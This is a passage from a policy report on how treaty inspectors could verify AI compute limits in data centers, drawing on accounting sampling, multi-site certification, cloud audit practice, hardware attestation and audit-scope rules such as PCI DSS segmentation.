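A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for badge approvals. Most failures come from haste or forgetfulness and are scattered through the year, no single one matters much, and cameras or locked cabinets limit the damage.

A small sample can miss a deliberate diversion large enough to matter. If inspectors check 60 of 100,000 accelerators and find nothing wrong, the host could still have replaced up to 4,900 of them with dummies. In 30 days, 4,900 accelerators provide about 3.5 million chip-hours, more than the 2 million that a banned training run needed in the earlier illustration. The host would also know the tolerable rate, so a government, unlike careless staff, could deliberately keep its diversion just below that rate, at 4.8% for example.

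So treaty inspectors should start from the number of accelerators that would matter and ask how many checks they need to find at least one. The IAEA takes this approach with nuclear material. Say the host has altered d items out of N, and the inspectors check n at random. Each altered item escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all d escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β gives

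n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

The approximation slightly overstates the number of checks. For 100,000 accelerators it gives:

| Accelerators swapped | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 300 |
| 100 | 690 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 6,700 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 95,000 |

At five minutes a check, one team would need 25 hours for 300 checks and about six weeks of eight-hour working days for 2,950. A 50% chance of detection may be enough to deter a state that has a lot to lose from exposure, and for the larger diversions it takes less than a quarter of the work.

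The accountants' and inspectors' formulas agree when there are 1,000 swaps among 100,000 items. That is a rate of 1%, and the AICPA table gives a limit of 1.0% for 300 clean items. The formulas diverge in larger populations. In a country with a million accelerators, 300 checks would still be enough to detect a 1% rate, but detecting 1,000 swaps would take about 2,990 checks.

Someone has to decide how many swapped accelerators would matter. For plutonium, the IAEA starts from 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that a state could make a bomb, and calculates how many containers the state would have to empty to get that much. A treaty could start from the size of a banned training run. A run of 2 million chip-hours needs about 230 accelerators running nonstop for a year. If 230 of 100,000 accelerators had been swapped, inspectors would need to check about 1,300 at random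 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If inspectors came every month, a host would have to divert about 2,800 accelerators to finish the run between visits, and 110 checks per visit would probably expose it. That is still about 1,300 checks a year. A host that instead diverted 230 accelerators for the whole year would have about a 22% chance of being caught at each visit, and about a 95% chance of being caught at least once in twelve visits, provided the inspectors draw a new sample each time.

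Inspectors would also need a way to deal with innocent errors. If one accelerator in a thousand is entered wrongly in the register because of a typing mistake, 2,950 checks will turn up about three such errors even if nobody has cheated. An accountant can report three exceptions and move on, but treaty inspectors would have to investigate each one, because one of them might be the swap they were looking for.

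### Servers and chip-hours

*AS 2315* also notes that a well-designed sample can achieve the same objective with fewer items. For accelerators, the design matters a lot because they usually sit eight to a server, and once a technician has opened a server, checking all eight takes little more time than checking one. If the host has scattered 1,000 swaps across many servers, inspectors who check all eight accelerators in each server need to open only about 38 servers to find a swap. If the host has swapped 125 whole servers instead, they need to open about 300, the same number as if they checked one accelerator in each. Since inspectors can't know which the host has done, they should plan for whole-server swaps.

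Inspectors could also sample the computing jobs that the accelerators ran. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors take part of the workload declared in the operator's register and re-run it in a data center that both sides trust. If the inspectors drew jobs at random, they would mostly get small ones, since large training runs are few. Accountants have the same problem with invoices. One of their solutions is to number every dollar in the ledger, draw dollars at random, and examine the invoice each dollar belongs to. A $10,000 invoice is then 100 times as likely to come up as a $100 one.

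Inspectors could draw chip-hours the same way. In the earlier hall with 7.2 million chip-hours a month, a disguised run of 2 million would occupy 28% of the register. Ten random draws would have about a 96% chance of including at least one chip-hour from the run. If the host spread the run evenly over ten such halls, inspectors would need about 107 draws across all ten for a similar chance, still a modest number. Re-running the sampled work is harder. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted computing infrastructure it requires "a tall order", and drawing a false entry is no use if the re-run fails to expose it.

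### Choosing which sites to visit

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can cover hundreds of sites, and the certification body may be able to visit only some of them. In MD 1, its mandatory document on organizations with many sites, IAF (2023) set the minimum for a first audit at the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. In each of the following two years, the minimum is 0.6 times the square root. At recertification it is the full square root again, or 0.8 times that if the management system has proved effective. A company with 100 sites would therefore get ten visits, then six, then six, and then ten or eight. The auditors also examine the company's central function, which runs the system, every year. (The IAF itself ceased operations on 1 January 2026 and refers readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.)

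Only a quarter of the sample has to be random. The auditors pick the rest by judgment, based on factors such as size, complaints and earlier findings, and they try to make the chosen sites as different from one another as possible. With ten visits, three must be random, so a site that doesn't stand out on these factors could have only about a 3% chance of a visit at the first audit, compared with 10% if all 100 sites had equal odds.

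Visiting the square root of the number of sites is a rule of thumb for spreading auditors' time, and it is not designed to give any particular chance of detection. Auditors visit a smaller share of sites as the organization grows, from 20% of 25 sites to 5% of 400. If five of 100 sites had hidden violations, ten random visits would find at least one about 42% of the time. To be 95% sure of finding a single bad site, inspectors would have to visit 95 of the 100.

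The rule makes more sense for its intended purpose. MD 1 permits sampling only where the sites do very similar work under one management system, like the branches of a bank. Otherwise the auditors must visit every site at the first audit and at recertification, and 30% of them in each year between. If any site has a major failing, the certification body must refuse the certificate for all of them until the organization has corrected it, and the organization can't avoid this by dropping the problem site from its application. A treaty could easily copy that last rule, but the assumption that the sites are alike would be harder to copy, because a state that hides a training run will have made one site different on purpose.

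For ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds conditions that take precedence over MD 1. HKCAS's *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025), from Hong Kong's accreditation scheme for certification bodies, lists these conditions. All the sites must operate under one centrally run system, and the client's internal audits must cover each of them. The certification body must choose which sites to sample partly by judgment and partly at random. It must also audit every site subject to significant risks before it grants the certificate.

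The condition about significant risks would affect the number of sites inspected under a treaty more than any other condition. Inspectors would probably treat every large accelerator site as a significant risk and visit them all, sampling only the smaller ones. But small sites could also pose risks. Scher and Thiergart use 5,000 chips as an example of an amount that several data centers could pool for one large run.

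Certification bodies have also found ways to do less than the rules intend. European Accreditation's *Question 42.6 IAF MD 1, Sampling and audit time calculation* describes one that merged some of a client's 26 small sites into "one site" before calculating its sample, which cut the sample from six sites to five. Another planned to question representatives of two sampled sites at the central office instead of visiting the sites, which European Accreditation's *Question 48.7 On-site evaluation for multi-site certifications* rejects. These firms were trying to save time, not to hide anything. A host state would have stronger reasons to argue about what counts as a site, so the treaty should define the term, perhaps by the number of accelerators within a given distance of each other.

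### Is the list complete?

All these numbers hold only if the population is complete and the host can neither predict nor influence the draw. If the host has left 5,000 accelerators out of the register, inspectors could check every entry and still learn nothing about the missing machines.

As with the badge log, auditors test whether a record is complete by comparing it with a second record that someone else keeps. They might check that names dropped from the payroll appear on the list of employees who left, or that equipment on suppliers' invoices appears in the asset register. Depreciation reduces taxable profit, so the company has a reason to include every server in its accounts, which makes them useful too.

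For accelerators, the best second list would come from outside the host's territory, such as a foreign manufacturer's sales records. Inspectors could check every serial number on it against the host's register, because a computer can compare two lists of 100,000 serial numbers in seconds. If they instead sampled 60 serial numbers from the sales records and found all 60 in the register, they could say with 95% confidence only that the register omits less than 4.9% of those sales. Sampling is worthwhile only where someone has to check cabinets in person.

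The IAEA already receives some information of this kind through its Voluntary Reporting Scheme. Krawec describes how states in the scheme share trade data beyond what their agreements require, including shipping routes, and may report every month or quarter instead of once a year. If chip-exporting states did the same, inspectors could check an importer's declaration against figures the importer did not write. This would not catch smuggled chips that appear in neither record. It would also help little with a host that makes its own accelerators, since one government could then control both records. Sampling also cannot find sites that appear on no list.

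Inside a declared hall, inspectors can sample physical positions instead of register entries. They count the cabinets, number the shelves, and draw positions such as cabinet 212, shelf 3. Whatever they find there, even an empty space, should match the register. The population sampled is then complete for that hall, though not necessarily for the rest of the site.

### Drawing the sample on the spot

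In a commercial audit, the client hands over a list, the auditor picks from it, and the client fetches the documents. MD 1 requires that the client have adequate time to prepare for site visits after learning which sites the auditors have chosen. Clients need that time to make the right people available, but a dishonest host could use it to bring in genuine accelerators from an unsampled site and return them after the visit.

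Inspectors and host could make the draw together, without trusting each other, as follows:

1. The host hands over its list of accelerators or positions. Both sides compute a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
2. Each side writes down a random twenty-digit number and seals it in an envelope.
3. They open the envelopes together, add the numbers and keep the last twenty digits. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers was, so each side only has to trust its own.
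4. Both sides enter the result into the same published program on their own computers, which should give them the same 300 positions on the list.
5. The inspectors go straight to the first cabinets while colleagues watch the exits.

The host must fix the list before it sees the random numbers, or it could assign the chosen positions to genuine accelerators. It must also have no time to move machines between the draw and the check. Since 300 checks take a team about three days, the inspectors would do better to draw a few dozen positions at a time, just before checking them. They should also stop the movement of machines between sites during the visit, or the host could present the same accelerators twice under different labels.

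Even with a joint draw, the host could influence the result by declaring some cabinets too sensitive to open. Managed access allows for this, and the request may be genuine. But if the host may withhold 1% of 100,000 accelerators, it can put all 1,000 swapped ones in the withheld cabinets, and no sample of the rest will find them. Inspectors would have to count the accelerators they could not reach as unverified and ask whether that many would be enough for a violation.

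Inspectors should probably choose part of the sample themselves, as certification auditors do. An intelligence agency may have told them to look at a particular cabinet, and a random draw of 300 accelerators from 100,000 would probably miss it. If the treaty gave them, say, 50 free choices per visit, they could look in the suspect cabinet and 49 others without revealing which one interested them.

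## Checking a facility without seeing customer data

A commercial auditor can test a facility without reading what its customers store there, because the audit is about how the operator protects the data. For example, a hospital that keeps patient records with a cloud company may want to know whether the company's staff or a stranger could open them. To find out, an auditor examines the list of accounts with permission to open the records, the rule for granting that permission, the log of who used it, and the setting that encrypts the disk. Reading a patient's file would not show who else could open it.

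Some audits more directly examine how a system handles data or what data it holds. A SOC 2 examination that covers processing integrity tests whether a system calculates correctly, and the accountant can often do this with invented data, such as a made-up customer whose invoice should come to a known total. Payment-card assessors have to know whether card numbers are stored where they shouldn't be. A search tool can look for strings of digits that have the right length and pass the arithmetic check built into card numbers, which about nine in ten random strings fail. It then reports how many it found and in which files, with most of the digits hidden. For example, the assessor can learn, without seeing any full card number, that a marketing spreadsheet holds 212 of them.

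### How auditors limit what they see

Auditors most often examine records of access to customer data instead of the data itself. If administrators opened customer storage 31 times in March, the auditor traces each entry to a customer request, much as with the badge log. These records can still expose confidential information. A file name can give away a merger or a diagnosis, and the name of a training job at an AI company might reveal to a rival which model is coming next and how large it is.

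The operator can replace customer names with codes. If the same customer always gets the same code, the auditor can still follow that customer through the access log, the ticket system and the backup schedule. PCI DSS also requires masking when card numbers are shown on screen, where most staff may see at most the digits that identify the bank and the last four. But the operator does the masking, so an auditor should pick a few codes and ask to see the original names. Otherwise a dishonest operator could hide one very large customer by giving it fifty codes.

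An auditor who watches an employee run a query needs no account on the system. The auditor can also ask for only a total, such as how many of 48,000 storage volumes have encryption switched off, without seeing the list of volumes. A total is easier to fake than a list, so the auditor can have the employee create an unencrypted volume and run the query again, which should raise the total by one.

Auditors also read some documents without taking copies. For example, operators hire security testers to look for weaknesses in their defenses, and the resulting report would help an attacker. So the auditor reads it on the operator's laptop and notes its date, the number of serious weaknesses and whether the operator fixed them. The drawback is that people who later review the auditor's work cannot see the same evidence.

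Finally, accountants restrict who may read a SOC 2 report, and operators usually make customers sign a nondisclosure agreement first. This works because the readers want reassurance and have little use for the operator's network diagram. Restricting readers reassures a host state much less when the rival it fears is one of them. The other techniques carry over better to treaty inspection because they limit what the inspectors learn.

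### Records that a client will not show

Certification bodies have a rule for clients who refuse to show something. It is clause 8.4.2 of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, which ISO titles "Access to organizational records", and HKCAS turns it into three questions for the firms it accredits:

1. Before the audit, does the certification body ask the client to report any information about its security management system that the auditors cannot review because it is confidential or sensitive? This includes records and information about how controls are designed and how well they work.
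2. Does the certification body determine whether it can adequately audit the system without that information?
3. If it can't, does it tell the client that the audit "cannot take place until appropriate access arrangements are granted"?

So the client decides what to hold back, and the certification body decides whether the audit can go on without it. The rule is old, and HKCAS includes the same three questions in its checklist for the previous edition. GLI, a certification body, assigns the responsibilities in its *ISO/IEC 27001 Audit Process Policy* (2026). The audit team leader asks the client and considers the answer with the audit program manager, who tells the client if the audit has to wait.

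A treaty could copy the division of roles, and should probably settle it before inspectors travel. It could not rely on the same consequence for delay, because a company that wants a certificate loses money while the audit waits, but a state hiding a training run would benefit from the wait. An accountant who meets a refusal partway through an engagement can at least state it in the opinion, and a treaty needs some equivalent consequence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation practice can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, and that an AI agreement could also define the refusal itself as a procedural breach.

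That presumption is harsh on a host with genuine secrets, so the treaty would have to limit in advance what can be disputed. It might list things inspectors never need to see, such as model weights and training code, and things the host may never refuse to show, such as a cabinet's serial numbers. Disputes would then be limited to items on neither list.

### What the assessor takes home

An auditor who sees no customer data still collects many records. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements For Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) requires payment-card assessors' firms to have a written process for protecting theirs, with physical, electronic and procedural safeguards. These include locked offices and cabinets, access to files only for those who need them, and strong encryption on laptops and removable drives. Every assessor must sign a confidentiality agreement,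 and the firm must keep what it learns private unless a legal authority requires disclosure.

The work papers, which are the evidence behind the report, must cover the whole assessment. They include network and data-flow diagrams, screenshots, configuration files, interview notes and test results. The firm must classify all of them as confidential, confirm before releasing the final report that it has kept everything, and retain the papers for at least three years. During that time the Council and its affiliates can ask to see them.

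The Council wants the papers so that it can check the assessors, and a long list helps it do that, but the same list would alarm a host state. The 2021 edition also dropped an earlier requirement to keep customer information off systems accessible from the internet. That was sensible given how firms work now, but a treaty inspectorate would want the old rule back because intelligence agencies would be trying to break into its systems.

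Assessors sometimes come across things they were not looking for. If an assessor learns of an actual or suspected breach of card data, the assessor's firm must notify the client in writing and remind the client of its duty to tell the card brands, rather than telling the brands itself. Treaty inspectors would need a similar rule for military projects they discover by accident, and telling the host is a reasonable start if the project is unrelated to the treaty.

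### Banks that audit a cloud provider together

European banks do more than read reports on their cloud providers. Regulators treat a bank's cloud provider as part of the bank's own controls. Under the European Banking Authority's (EBA) 2019 outsourcing guidelines, banks should not rely only on certificates over time for important functions. Several banks may audit a provider together. Banks should also avoid or reduce risks to the provider's other clients, including risks to confidentiality.

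*Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)* (Girg and Bahnemann, 2018) describes how the banks organized this. Girg and Bahnemann both worked for the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which helped start the group in 2017. Each participating institution must already be a client of the provider, hold unrestricted audit rights in its contract, and supply at least one auditor and one legal contact. The provider signs waivers of its nondisclosure agreements so that the participants can talk to each other. They agree on the scope, inspect the data centers and operations centers, and share all plans, evidence and reports among themselves. The provider checks the observations for factual errors, and then each bank decides what they mean for its business. Institutions that don't take part in an audit may learn about the method but not about the provider.

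A joint audit saves the provider work. In the presenters' illustration, two separate audits take 100 units of effort each, while a joint one takes 80 units for the common part and 20 for each bank, or 120 in total. If the same figures held for 50 banks, the provider would need 1,080 units instead of 5,000.

Providers did not welcome the idea at first. In a talk published by the software company HashiCorp, a Deutsche Börse speaker recalled that a full audit did not fit the culture of the American cloud company the exchange first approached. Agreeing on a format took workshops with the providers and the regulator. The group now audits the large providers regularly, and AWS said it had more than 50 member institutions at the time of the fifth yearly audit. Google Cloud described a fully remote audit of about six months in which the banks' auditors looked at live systems, reviewed samples and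 interviewed specialists.

The rules have since moved into legislation. The draft successor to the 2019 guidelines concentrates on services other than IT, according to the European Banking Authority's *The EBA launches consultation on its draft Guidelines on third-party risk management* (2025). Cloud contracts come under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (European Union, 2022), which gives financial firms and their regulators unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit for important services. They may also copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the provider's operations. If an audit would affect other clients' rights, the firm has the right to agree on "alternative assurance levels", meaning some other form of proof.

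Several features would suit a treaty among many states. Each state could send its own inspectors, all of them would see the same evidence, and no state would have to accept another's conclusion. But the banks can share evidence because none of them is trying to harm the provider or each other, and the provider accepts their audits because it wants their business. A deceptive host could also exploit the clause about other clients by placing a forbidden project in a commercial cloud and saying that those clients' privacy prevents a visit. If a treaty had such a clause, inspectors would have to be free to reject the proposed alternative to a visit.

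The banks also examine only part of the cloud. Girg and Bahnemann's scope is "security OF the cloud", which covers the compound, the hardware, the network, the provider's staff and the software that keeps customers apart. Customers are responsible for whatever they run on top of that, and the joint audit excludes it, although it is the part that matters most to AI inspectors.

### One reader for many buyers

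Firmware is the software built into a device such as a network card or a disk drive. Server buyers worry that it contains security holes, but manufacturers don't want every buyer reading their source code. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs, started a program called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) to deal with this.

The manufacturer hires a review firm from the project's approved list and gives it the source code. The firm reports the flaws it finds to the manufacturer, which can fix them. It then signs a short public report that identifies the device, the firmware version, any remaining weaknesses and their severity, and the hash of the firmware. The buyer compares that hash with the hash of the firmware on the delivered machines. If they match, the buyer has the version the reviewers examined, and has confirmed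 this without seeing the source code. Any later update needs a new review.

In a treaty, firmware checks would be most directly useful for the inspectors' own cameras and power meters, which both sides have to trust. Reviewers from both sides could read the firmware once and agree on its hash, and either side could check at every visit that the installed firmware still matches.

The same method, with reviewers reading a training program and publishing its hash, would work less well for the host's software. Firmware changes a few times a year, while engineers may change training code every day. A hash also identifies the program but doesn't show how it was used. The same code can train a small model for a week or a huge one for three months, depending on a settings file. Reviewers also can't forget a leading company's training code once they have read it, which is a bigger problem when they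 work for a rival government than when they work for a security firm with a reputation to protect.

### Which treaty claims need the workload

According to Baker and colleagues, many possible rules on AI models, data and code pose the same problem of finding out what the host used, so that someone can test it. They say inspectors have to verify that the host has accurately described its declared uses of large-scale computing and that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centers. Commercial methods help mostly with known data centers, where inspectors can account for the machines.

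The table sorts some claims a treaty might contain.

| Claim by the host | What counts and controls can contribute | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The hall holds at most 10,000 accelerators | Nearly everything: a count, the register, the power supply | Halls elsewhere |
| No accelerator has left since the last visit | Seals, cameras, exit records | What the accelerators computed |
| The hall stood idle in March | Readings from a meter both sides trust | Very small jobs |
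| Only 40 named people can copy the model's weights | Access lists, settings, logs | Copies stored elsewhere |
| The hall was too small to break the training limit | A count multiplied by time and speed | Runs shared with other halls |
| The hall answered users and trained nothing | Little beyond clues | The workload |
| A large training run stayed below the limit | An upper bound that is too high to help | The workload |
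| The model in use is the one that passed the safety tests | A hash of the stored file | Which model the accelerators actually loaded |

Inspectors can check some claims about workloads from the number of accelerators and how long they have been in place, without seeing the workloads. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so 1,000 of them would need about 116 days at full speed to reach the limit. If inspectors can show that the 1,000 accelerators have been in place for only 60 days and were not combined with others, they can rule out a violation without knowing what the machines were doing. But 10,000 accelerators could reach the limit in less than 12 days, so the same evidence would not be enough. The treaty would also have to specify the numerical precision of the operations it counts, since these chips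 run faster at lower precision.

A cap on hardware is much easier to audit than a rule about how the hardware is used. States that want inspections soon might therefore prefer to limit the number of accelerators, even though that number is a rather crude measure of danger.

A cloud company with excellent controls can make the remaining claims harder to check. Its SOC 2 report may well show that its staff cannot look inside customers' machines, a protection customers pay for. In that case, the company also can't tell an inspector what those machines were computing. Its billing records do show how many accelerators each customer rented and for how long. They are better evidence than a log only the host keeps, because the customer has a copy and would complain about an overcharge. But renting 5,000 accelerators for 60 days produces the same bill whether the customer trains a new model or runs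 a weather simulation.

### Proving what ran without showing it

The search for card numbers suggests a possible solution, since the assessor used a program to learn about the content without seeing it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes something similar for a whole data center. Some chips can already prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. The industry calls this platform attestation, which is different from an accountant's attestation. Confidential computing builds on it by running a program in a sealed area of the chip and letting outsiders verify which code is running there.

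Aarne would join these pieces and add tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can verify. An operator could then prove facts such as a model's general architecture without revealing its weights. Customers and regulators could use this too, so the technology doesn't have to wait for a treaty. But the pieces are a patchwork, and Aarne argues that they need more research and precise standards, because governments can't mandate or agree on technology that nobody has specified.

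The proof also depends on the chip's security. Baker and colleagues think security features inside the chips would give the clearest view of how the host uses them, but they list unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side may not trust. Insecure accelerators might need replacing. A Chinese inspector checking American chips would have to rely on secret keys that an American company put in them, and an American inspector checking Chinese chips would have the same problem with a Chinese company's keys.

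Even a perfect system that answers only yes or no reveals something about the model. One answer contains almost no information compared with the model's weights, but the answer to "Does the model use this training method?" could help a competitor a great deal. The parties would have to fix the questions in the treaty, or at least let the host veto new ones, though a host could use the veto to hide a violation. This problem has no known neat solution, but a short list of questions about size and required tests would probably protect both sides better than a general right to ask.

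### When the count itself is secret

Checking claims through counts and controls can also expose secrets. A commercial operator shows its auditor the full equipment register with little worry, but a state's exact number of accelerators may reveal how much computing its military or its leading AI company can call on. The network layout shows how many accelerators can work together on one job, which indicates the largest model the site could train. A detailed power reading can show when a run started, how often it crashed and when it finished. Drawings of the power feeds and cooling pipes could help a saboteur.

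The host and the inspectors can reduce the exposure by reporting less than they measure. If the limit is 10,000 accelerators and the inspectors count 7,312, they can tell the other state only that the facility is below the limit. A meter can report the month's total energy instead of a reading every second. Inspectors still need the detailed figures to do the checking, so this protects the host from the report's readers more than from the inspectors. It also prevents the other state from checking the inspectors' calculations.

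For sampling, the host can hash each register entry separately, with a long random number added, and give the inspectors only the hashes. After the draw, it reveals the 300 chosen entries and their random numbers, and the inspectors check the entries against the hashes and the machines. The host can't change an entry after the draw, and the inspectors never see the other 99,700. They can still count the hashes, so the total stays secret only if the treaty lets the host add blank entries, and the inspectors would then have to draw a larger sample.

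The work papers collect all these details in one place. Three years of diagrams, screenshots and interview notes from every large data center in a country would be valuable to a rival's intelligence service, and perhaps useful for choosing targets in a war. The exception for disclosure to a legal authority is harmless for a payment-card assessor, but it would let a treaty inspector's own government demand the file. The United States and China had a long dispute over access to accountants' audit files, which are much less sensitive.

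An AI inspectorate could leave its papers in the host country. The IAEA's standard agreement with states that have given up nuclear weapons allows this for design information that a state considers particularly sensitive. The agency examines the information on the state's premises, and the state must keep it available for further examination. An AI inspectorate could store its file in a room that opens only with both sides' keys and take home a hash of the file, which would expose any later changes. A fire could still destroy the evidence, so the treaty would have to put that risk on the host, for example by requiring a repeat inspection.

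## Setting the boundary of an audit

An audit's evidence covers only its scope, meaning the places, systems and activities that the auditors agreed to examine. A clean report on one building is no evidence about the building next door. In a commercial audit, the client usually has a large part in setting the scope and has a reason to keep it narrow, because every extra system costs money to document and test. A state hiding a training run would have a much stronger reason to keep the scope narrow.

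### Who draws the line

In a SOC 2 examination, management writes the description of the system, including the service and the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data behind it. The security criteria are compulsory, and management chooses which others apply. The accountant checks that the description is accurate and doesn't mislead by omission. If it accurately represents the service it covers, the accountant has no duty to ask why it leaves out the company's other data center.

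Suppliers make the boundary of an audit harder to set. A software company may run its service on rented servers, so the server owner's guards and locks help to protect it. Under the inclusive method, management's description of its system covers the supplier's controls as well, and the accountant tests them. Under the carve-out method, which is far more common, management names the supplier, lists the controls it assumes the supplier has, and leaves them out of the examination. The accountant still tests how management monitors the supplier, which management may do by reading the supplier's own SOC 2 report. Customers who want to know about the supplier's controls must also get that report and check that it covers the same months. The supplier's report may in turn leave out the controls of the building's owner.

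Carve-outs, which leave a contractor's work outside the audit of the company that hired it, are sensible in commerce because a large cloud provider can't admit every customer's accountant. Under a treaty, however, a host could pass responsibility along a chain of contractors until it reached one that nobody had inspected. If a treaty allowed carve-outs at all, it would need a rule that whatever one operator leaves out must appear in another operator's declaration.

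An ISO/IEC 27001 client defines the scope of its own management system, which can be the whole company or one office. It then compares its controls with the standard's list of 93 and records in a Statement of Applicability which ones it needs and why it has excluded the others. The certification body can challenge a scope that ignores obvious links to the rest of the business or an exclusion that the client's risk assessment doesn't support. But the client can certify its support desk in Dublin and leave out its data centers. The certificate states the scope, often in a single sentence that customers don't read closely. The scope matters even more when another country accepts the certificate without a fresh audit.

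PCI DSS gives the client much less freedom to set the scope, because it depends on where the card data goes. The scope covers the people, processes and technologies that store, process or transmit the data, and every system that connects to them or could affect their security. *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2017), written for an earlier version of the standard, advises companies to assume that everything is in scope until they have verified otherwise. On a "flat" network, where any machine can reach any other, one computer that handles card numbers brings the whole network into scope.

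A company can reduce the scope through segmentation, using firewalls, physical barriers or other controls to isolate the card systems from everything else. The separation must hold even if an attacker takes full control of an excluded machine. Under the 2017 guidance, testers must try to break through it at least once a year, or every six months at service providers.

The company drafts the scope, and the assessor confirms it. According to the assessment firm Schellman, version 4.0 requires the company to review the scope every year, which was previously only recommended, so both sides must now validate it. Under the requirement's text, as reproduced by Securitm, the company must also justify each environment it leaves out.

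Tier Certification has a physical boundary that includes the power and cooling systems serving the computers, but not the computers themselves. It also gives little weight to the public grid, because the Uptime Institute treats the site's own generators as the dependable source of power. Treaty inspectors would probably care more about the grid connection, because a meter there would measure nearly all the electricity that a site without its own power plant uses.

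### A campus with three halls

In a hypothetical campus with three data halls, the operator rents individual racks in halls A and B to dozens of companies. One AI developer leases all of hall C, where it has installed 8,000 accelerators and its own network to train models. The operator provides the building, guards, power and cooling.

According to an article in Lawfare, colocation, in which companies rent space in a shared building, accounts for more than 90% of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity. Tenants share electricity, cooling and network connections, and rival companies' equipment can be one rack apart.

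Suppose everyone on the campus is honest and has passed every audit. A reader who wants to know about hall C would find the following.

| Document | What it could show about hall C | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's SOC 2 report | Whether the guards, outer doors, power and cooling worked, if management included the hall | The tenant's machines, staff and network |
| Tenant's SOC 2 report | How the tenant controls access, but only if a service it sells runs there | The operator's guards and locks, if carved out; the whole hall, if it only trains models |
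| Operator's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | That the operator manages its own security risks at the sites named | Individual test results; how the tenant manages its risks |
| Operator's PCI DSS attestation | Nothing, if the hall holds no card data and segmentation separates it | Everything in the hall |
| Tier award | How well the hall's power and cooling should withstand failures, if the award names it | What the tenant has plugged in |

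Someone could read all five documents and still not know whether hall C contained 8,000 accelerators or none. The operator could also leave hall C out of its SOC 2 description for an innocent reason, such as the tenant employing its own guards. A customer in hall A would have no reason to complain, but a foreign government reading the report might not realize that a third hall existed.

### What existing standards miss in an AI hall

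Bringing hall C into scope would help less than it seems, because the standards were written for a different kind of facility. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis published on 25 February by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, surveyed widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It examined where each standard's assumptions about a data center's layout, its security checkpoints and what its defenders can see no longer hold for AI. The analysis dealt with the simplest case, a data center with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models.

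Its main finding was that nobody designed the common standards to secure AI training. It does not call them bad standards, and many of their controls still apply, but AI companies have to improvise the rest. Four of the gaps matter particularly for a treaty:

- **Accelerator networks.** Conventional security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving a data center. In a training cluster, enormous volumes of data move between the accelerators, and the points where a defender would normally inspect traffic do not exist. Baker and colleagues would put their network taps in this part of the system, so treaty designers would have to create an inspection point that commercial security also lacks.
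- **Management systems.** Each server usually has a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, through which administrators can restart it or update it remotely. An intruder who takes over these controllers, or the software that schedules jobs and manages the network, can spread through the whole cluster. The controllers also record power draw and temperature, which inspectors would like to have, but the host administers them.
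- **Firmware.** The operator has to trust the firmware in every accelerator, network card and switch. Few companies make this hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better. Inspectors who relied on what the hardware reported about itself would have to trust the same software.
- **Checkpoints.** During a long training run, the developer regularly saves the partly trained model so that the run can resume after a failure. Each saved checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and existing standards do too little to protect it. For a treaty, the larger concern is that the host could carry a checkpoint to another hall and continue the run there.

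The analysis is about protecting an operator from foreign spies and disloyal staff. It recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an "overlay", a supplement that adapts them to AI clusters. An operator could follow all this advice and still run a forbidden training job, because the advice is meant to protect the operator's work, whatever that work is.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, concludes that established standards, guidelines and best practices for AI data-center security are lacking. It compares AI data centers with the supercomputers that scientists use, for which NIST already has security guidance. The draft lists threats and basic remedies, so it is groundwork for a standard that auditors could use later. It covers access, management, computing and data storage, and leaves the site perimeter, building,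 power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a related effort. An AI treaty would need to cover most of those excluded parts first, because inspectors would count chips and measure electricity there.

NIST published the draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It has not issued a final version. The week before it published the draft, the agency held an online workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*, as part of its work toward standards. The agenda included a talk on a framework for an AI data-center standard from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and others on standards from RAND, a research organization, and the SL5 Task Force. NIST is also writing overlays for AI systems in general, and took early feedback on an outline of one of them until 13 February 2026.

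The SL5 group is further along, having published a first version of its own *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report for protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

These standards would give auditors common terms for clusters and checkpoints, which treaty drafters could borrow. But some protections against spies would also obstruct inspectors. The workshop included a talk on shielding AI sites to block signals an eavesdropper could use. Inspectors outside a shielded hall would lose those signals too, so the treaty would have to give them sensors inside it or a meter on the power supply.

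### Letting the scope follow the accelerators

A treaty could copy PCI DSS and put every place that holds accelerators in scope, along with any system that connects to them. The host would have to prove that each exclusion was justified. This would suit a reader who distrusts the host much better than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 does, because the host couldn't narrow the scope just by writing a shorter description.

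Suppose halls A and B on the imaginary campus hold 1,500 accelerators each, and the treaty requires continuous monitoring of any cluster with more than 10,000. If the host could draw the boundaries, it would declare three separate clusters of 8,000, 1,500 and 1,500, and none would need monitoring. Under a version of the flat-network rule, halls with a fast connection between them would count as one cluster, in this case of 11,000. To have them counted separately, the host would have to remove the connecting cables and let inspectors check and seal the ducts.

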